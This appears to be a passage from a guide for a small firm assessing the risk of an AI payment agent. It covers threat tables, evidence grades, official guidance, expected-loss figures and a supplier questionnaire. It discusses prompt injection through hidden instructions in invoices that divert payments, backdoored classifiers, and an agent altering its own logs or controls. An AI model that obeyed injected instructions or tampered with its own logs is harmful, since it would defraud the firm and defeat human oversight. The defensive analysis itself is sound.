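| The partner's agent sends a false confirmation | Agent card: untrusted text, tools, tests | Compare replies with signed delivery notes |
| The agent leaks data | Where the tool sends data; the developer's results on improper disclosure; terms on logging and training | Watch outgoing connections during a test |
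| Somebody steals or misuses a login | Credentials and scopes in the tool's disclosures | Try expired and revoked tokens |
| A fault makes the agent repeat an action | Error behaviour; rate limits | Simulate a timeout after a draft |
| False details persist in the agent's memory | None for the firm's own memory; the agent card for the partner's | Keep bank details out of the notes |
| The agent alters its own logs or controls | None | Store logs where the agent cannot write |

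Suppliers can document little about the last two threats, because the firm designed the memory and the logs. The firm also needs to test the system with every part connected.

### Grading the evidence

A published failure rate should carry more weight in the assessment than an advertising claim. Five grades of evidence are enough for a small firm.

| Grade | What the firm has | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
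| Checked | Its own test of the version and tools it uses | Use the upper end of the interval |
| Independent | An outside tester's result, with the method | Use the upper end, and confirm with a small local test |
| Described | The supplier's result, with the attacks, attempts and safeguards | Use it to choose between suppliers; test before relying on it |
| Asserted | A claim such as "robust against injection", or a rate without a method | Treat it as missing |
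| Missing | Nothing | Assume the worse case |

A result drops one grade if it comes from another version, another channel or a setup with different safeguards. Suppose the system card for the hosted model gives a 1% attack success rate for instructions hidden in web pages. The payment agent reads PDF invoices, so the result counts as asserted, and the firm has no usable figure for invoices until it runs a test. This rule is strict and will annoy developers who report their methods carefully, but the firm can still prefer their models.

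The grades also apply to disclosures without numbers. A matching hash is checked evidence about which file the firm has. The logistics company's statement that its agent cannot edit delivery records is only asserted. Putting the statement in a contract gives the company a reason to make sure the statement is true, but does not raise its grade.

### What official guidance asks for

Two Singapore government bodies have issued guidance. The Cyber Security Agency's (CSA's) *Securing Agentic AI*, dated 17 June 2026, is an addendum to two 2024 publications, one with security principles and one with practical measures that system owners may consider. The addendum is also for system owners, so it addresses organisations like the payment firm as well as companies that train models.

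GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, links 46 risks to 108 controls in its *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025). Under one control, organisations that plan to deploy a model should first get its system card or model card and check what it reports about risks, safety results and limitations that affect their own use. They should then use the card to choose further safeguards and tests. They should treat an unavailable or incomplete card as a red flag about the provider's trustworthiness.

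GovTech assigns this control to two risks: that a model does not behave as its users intend, and that it isn't capable enough. It does not assign the control to the risk of a poisoned or backdoored model, where a published model card is only one sign of a trustworthy developer, along with security audits, a policy for disclosing flaws and documented handling of data. This division is sensible because a developer can describe a model's known failures but may not know about a backdoor. For all three risks, GovTech also requires human approval of high-impact actions, so the clerk must still approve them even when the card is good.

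Treating a missing card as a red flag takes some judgement. Staufer and colleagues found that even prominent agents seldom have their own system cards. Most people who fine-tune a small classifier have never written a card. If a large laboratory has no card for its model, that suggests it chose not to publish one, whereas a hobbyist may simply never have been asked. The firm should grade the evidence as missing in both cases, but it can learn much about the supplier's honesty only from the laboratory's omission.

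Under GovTech's controls for tools, an organisation should test an MCP server against its publisher's documentation before putting it into service. It should run the server in an isolated environment, watch its network connections and file access, and confirm that it behaves as documented. The accounting tool's publisher, for example, disclosed that it sends suppliers' names to one sanctions-screening company. If the server contacts a second address during the test, the firm has found either an error in the disclosure or a more serious problem. Without the disclosure, the firm would have no list to check the connections against.

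In the EU, Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for high-risk AI systems. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model and the system are regulated separately and often have different providers. The model developer's documents can therefore inform the builder's assessment but cannot replace it. A draft European standard for Article 9 requires the assessment to consider how autonomous the system is and how much its behaviour adapts during operation, both of which depend largely on the builder's choices.

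The payment agent probably falls outside Article 9. Nannini and colleagues list invoice processing among the usual tasks of finance agents, and treat such an agent as high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. Their advice is still useful to the firm. They argue that a provider should first list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, which is nearly the same as mapping the workflow. Their account of the standard is based on working drafts from January 2026, and the final text may differ.

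American guidance is less useful for a risk assessment. OpenAI's August 2026 guide cites NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and a summary by CAISI, NIST's AI centre, of responses to a request for information on agent security. The summary can show a firm which problems worry other organisations, but a buyer can't ask a supplier to conform to it.

### The payment agent in figures

The following figures are all illustrative. Suppose the firm receives ten emails a month with hidden instructions that aim to divert a payment, and that the clerk stops 90% of the bad drafts. The expected number of incidents a year is

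12 × emails per month × attack success rate × share of bad drafts that the clerk misses.

A 1% attack success rate gives 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 incidents a month, or 0.12 a year. A 5% rate gives 0.6 a year. If the firm has no robustness evidence and assumes 50%, the estimate is 6 a year.

Suppose each incident costs €10,000, the most that one draft can pay, and the firm recovers nothing. It has three options:

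- adopt version 2 and rely on the clerk;
- adopt version 2 and phone the supplier before paying any account that is not on file, which costs €3,000 a year in staff time and stops 90% of the bad payments the clerk misses;
- stay with version 1, have the bank pay only accounts on file, and let a clerk handle the other accounts by hand, which costs €4,000 a year.

The table adds each option's expected loss to its cost. It assumes the third option prevents this kind of theft completely. It leaves out ordinary invoice fraud against the clerk, which the firm faced before it had an agent.

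| Evidence | Attack success rate | Incidents a year with the clerk alone | Clerk alone | Clerk and phone call | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good result that fits the agent | 1% | 0.12 | **€1,200** | €3,120 | €4,000 |
| Weaker result that fits the agent | 5% | 0.6 | €6,000 | **€3,600** | €4,000 |
| None | 50%, assumed | 6 | €60,000 | €9,000 | **€4,000** |

The cheapest option is different in each row, so the evidence affects the decision. The clerk alone is cheapest while the rate is below about 2.8%, and the phone call is cheapest from there to about 8.3%. Above that, the firm should keep version 1. The 50% assumed for a model without evidence doesn't have to be right, because 20% would lead to the same choice.

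The tool publisher's disclosures matter as much as the model developer's. The firm can use €10,000 as the loss only because the publisher states that its server enforces the cap on each draft. If the server allowed larger drafts and a typical theft were €50,000, then even at a 1% attack success rate, the clerk alone would cost €6,000 a year and the phone call €3,600. Losing the cap would raise the expected loss as much as a fivefold rise in the attack success rate would.

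Averages can also mislead a firm with little cash. An expected 0.12 incidents a year means roughly an 11% chance of at least one in any year, if incidents occur independently. The server limits drafts to €50,000 a day. If losing that much in one day would put the firm out of business, the firm should get the daily limit lowered before it compares average costs.

### Testing the assumptions

The calculation multiplies a few guesses, so an error in any of them carries through to the answer. The next table starts from the 1% case and changes the assumptions most likely to be wrong.

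| Change | Incidents a year with the clerk alone | Clerk alone | Clerk and phone call | Version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten fraudsters sends ten emails | 1.2 | €12,000 | €4,200 | **€4,000** |
| The same, but the firm blocks a sender after the first bad draft | 0.48 | €4,800 | **€3,480** | €4,000 |
| The clerk stops only half of the bad drafts | 0.6 | €6,000 | **€3,600** | €4,000 |
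| Ten emails each, and the clerk stops only half | 6 | €60,000 | €9,000 | **€4,000** |
| The agent lacks the filter used in the developer's test, and the rate is 30% | 3.6 | €36,000 | €6,600 | **€4,000** |

Fraudsters who retry send more emails, so the clerk sees more bad drafts and eventually misses one. Blocking the sender limits each fraudster to one draft. The relevant rate is then the share of fraudsters who get a draft through within ten attempts, which depends on how similar those attempts are. The second row uses 4%, the illustrative result of the firm's own injection test.

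The clerk's 90% is the easiest figure to overestimate. A clerk who spots most typing errors may catch far fewer injections, because the agent shows a familiar supplier and the correct amount. GovTech wants the approval screen to show exactly what the agent will do, why it chose the action and what could follow. For version 2, the screen has to show the account number beside the one on file. The firm could also test the clerk by mixing 20 false drafts into a month's work on a copy of the system. If the clerk stopped 18 of them, the 95% interval for the share missed would still run from about 1% to 32%.

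The clerk and the phone call can also fail together. On a busy day, the same person might approve the draft and skip the call, or dial a number printed on the fraudulent invoice. If the call stops only half of what the clerk misses, then at a 5% attack success rate the second option costs €6,000 a year instead of €3,600. That is no better than having no call, and version 1 becomes the cheapest. The bank's list of accounts does not depend on anyone's attention, so it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the clerk.

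Ordinary errors can combine to cancel out the benefit of a good robustness result. In the fourth row, the model has a 1% attack success rate, but the firm expects as many incidents as it does at a 50% rate in the first table. This problem would not appear in any system card, because the developer doesn't know how persistent the firm's attackers are or how carefully the firm's clerk works.

The published rate may also come from tests with different tools. The 30% in the last row is close to the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser without safeguards. The firm can replace that figure with the result of its own test, whose size depends on the decision. If the firm tries 35 different invoices with hidden instructions and none succeeds, the upper bound for that kind of attack is just above 8%, which is low enough to justify version 2 with phone calls. To justify relying on the clerk alone, the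 firm needs about 107 attempts with no successes.

The interval around the 4% from the firm's injection test reached 8.5%. At that rate, and with senders blocked after one bad draft, the phone call costs €4,020 a year and version 1 costs €4,000, which is a tie given how rough the figures are. The test used version 1 of the tool, and version 2 gives attackers more to target. The firm should therefore keep version 1 for now, and repeat the test with the new field if paying by hand becomes a burden.

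No supplier's document helps the firm check the figure of ten emails a month. The firm can count the injections that its mail filter and clerk catch, but that count leaves out any that nobody noticed.

### When a supplier does not answer

The firm asked the logistics company about its agent's tools and memory and has received no reply. The firm has five ways to proceed, and can combine them.

When a supplier's documents omit a result, the firm should first assume one at least as bad as the worst published result for a comparable product. If the firm assumed an average result instead, every supplier with a below-average result would gain by withholding it. A supplier that replies "we have not tested this" deserves some credit for candour, but the firm should use the same figure.

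The next step is usually to cut permissions, because the firm can do this without anyone else's cooperation. It can set its harness to accept only the four fixed statuses from the logistics company's agent, send that agent only order numbers, and rely on its confirmations only for invoices under €500, with a clerk checking larger ones. After these changes, most of the unanswered questions matter much less.

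Testing can answer some of the remaining questions, such as how often the agent is wrong in normal use, but it cannot establish what the agent remembers or which subcontractors it uses. The firm should not attack a partner's system without permission.

Contract terms are useful for facts that the firm cannot observe, but they mostly help after something has gone wrong. If a false confirmation leads to a €10,000 loss, the firm may recover the money under a liability clause, unless the logistics company disputes the cause or its liability is capped at a lower amount. Developers of hosted models rarely negotiate with small customers, so the firm may have to accept their standard terms and use whatever settings they offer, such as an option to keep its data out of training.

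Changing supplier makes most sense when the part is easy to replace and the missing fact could change the decision. Both are true of the classifier, since many people publish document classifiers and a backdoor in this one could mark false invoices as checked. The logistics company delivers the firm's goods, so the firm is unlikely to replace it over an agent card, but it can stop using the company's agent and telephone instead.

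### A one-page request to suppliers

The same page of requests can go to every supplier. It includes threat models and past security audits, which OpenAI recommends asking for when a company takes on a new vendor.

> **Security information for [product and version]**
>
> We plan to use this product in an agent that reads suppliers' emails and drafts payments. A member of staff approves each draft. Please reply by [date]. If you cannot answer a question, please write "not tested", "not known" or "cannot share".
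>
> 1. Which exact version do your answers describe? How much notice will you give before it changes?
> 2. Which uses do you advise against? Have you tested the product inside an agent with tools?
> 3. In your tests, how often did hidden instructions in documents, tool replies or other agents' messages succeed? Please give the number of cases, the attempts per case, the source of the attacks and the safeguards that were on.
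> 4. Which of those safeguards come with the product, and which must we build?
> 5. Which other models, datasets and services does the product depend on? Who could have altered them?
> 6. What can the product read, change and send, and to whom? What is the smallest set of permissions it needs?
> 7. What limits do your servers enforce on amounts and on the number of calls?
> 8. Which of our data do you keep, for how long, and do you train models on it?
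> 9. Which known weaknesses have you not yet fixed, and what do you suggest we do about them?
> 10. How can we check that our copy of the file, tool definition or agent card is genuine?
> 11. Can you share a threat model and a summary of your latest outside security audit?
> 12. Who should we tell if we find a flaw, and how soon will you tell us if you find one?

Questions 1, 3, 6 and 7 affect the payment agent's calculation most, so the firm should press for those if a supplier will answer only a few. A developer that signed the EU's Code normally has 14 days to answer questions that fall under it. Otherwise there is no such deadline, and the firm should use the worse case if it has no answer by the date in its request.

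The answers that matter most belong in the contract.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to |
|---|---|
| Changes | Give 30 days' notice of a new version, tool definition or subcontractor, and keep the old version available in the meantime |
| Accuracy | Correct a security statement within a fixed time after learning that it is wrong |
| Data | Not train on the firm's data, and not log it beyond an agreed purpose and period |
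| Testing | Allow injection tests on a test account |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours any breach or flaw that could affect the firm |
| Evidence | Keep logs of the firm's calls for a year and provide them after an incident |
| Liability | Cover losses from a false statement about tools, permissions or memory, up to a stated sum |

In a separate control for the data term, GovTech asks organisations to obtain legally binding agreements that the companies hosting their models will not train on or log their data, to set the matching options in the product, and to keep records of both. The settings matter because a right to opt out has no effect until someone uses it. A firm that also wants the evidence term must agree on what the logs contain, or the two terms will conflict.

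### When permission limits are worth more than documents

The calculation also shows the most that further evidence could be worth to the firm. Without any evidence, the firm would choose version 1, at €4,000 a year. If it then learned that the attack success rate was 1%, it could rely on the clerk and save €2,800 a year. It would save €400 if the rate turned out to be 5%, and nothing if it was 50%. If the firm considers the three rates equally likely, knowing the true rate is worth about €1,070 a year on average. A security company's test would probably cost more than that, so a firm with no results yet should keep the limit rather than pay for a test.

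A small firm can generally limit the agent instead of seeking more documents when three conditions hold. First, something outside the model, such as the bank or a token's scope, must enforce the limit. Second, the agent must be able to do its main job within that limit. Third, the firm must be able to afford the largest loss the limit still allows. Version 1 meets these conditions, since the agent can pay most suppliers without the new field.

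Limiting an agent's permissions is a poor substitute for good prompt injection test results when the agent needs the dangerous permission for its main job. An agent that answers suppliers' questions about their accounts has to read confidential records and send messages, so a manipulated model can leak data without exceeding its permissions. The firm would need either a model with good test results or a person to read every message before it is sent.

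A firm that relies on limits still needs a few facts from its suppliers. It needs to know which permissions a tool requires so that it can restrict the token sensibly, and whether any spending limit is enforced, because a limit that exists only in a schema's description would not prevent overspending. For the accounting tool, the answers to questions 6 and 7 may be all the documentation the firm needs.

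### Recording the decision and reopening it

The decision record can fit on a page. For the payment agent, it would state that the finance director accepts version 1 with the bank's list and the clerk's approval, that the logistics company's agent may confirm only invoices under €500, and that the evidence on that agent's tools is missing. It should also list the assumptions behind the calculation, because some will change.

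These events should reopen the assessment:

- a new version of the hosted model, the classifier, a tool definition or the partner's agent;
- a change in what the agent can reach or do unsupervised, such as a new data source or a waived approval;
- a published flaw or backdoor in any component or its ancestors;
- more injected emails than the firm assumed;
- a supplier's correction of an earlier answer;
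- any bad payment that gets past the clerk.

The firm can take some thresholds from the calculation. For example, if it had chosen version 2 with the clerk alone at a 1% attack success rate, the phone call would become worthwhile at about 28 injected emails a month. GovTech also recommends recording the agent's normal behaviour, including which tools it uses and how its decisions are distributed, and setting alerts for unusual changes. A sudden rise in drafts just under €10,000 would warrant an alert even if every supplier's document were up to date.

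After a bad payment, the firm should stop the agent and revoke its access before reassessing the risk. OpenAI points out that these are separate operations, because a token that another service already holds can stay valid after the task ends. The firm should write down who does each, and practise both before the agent drafts its first real payment.
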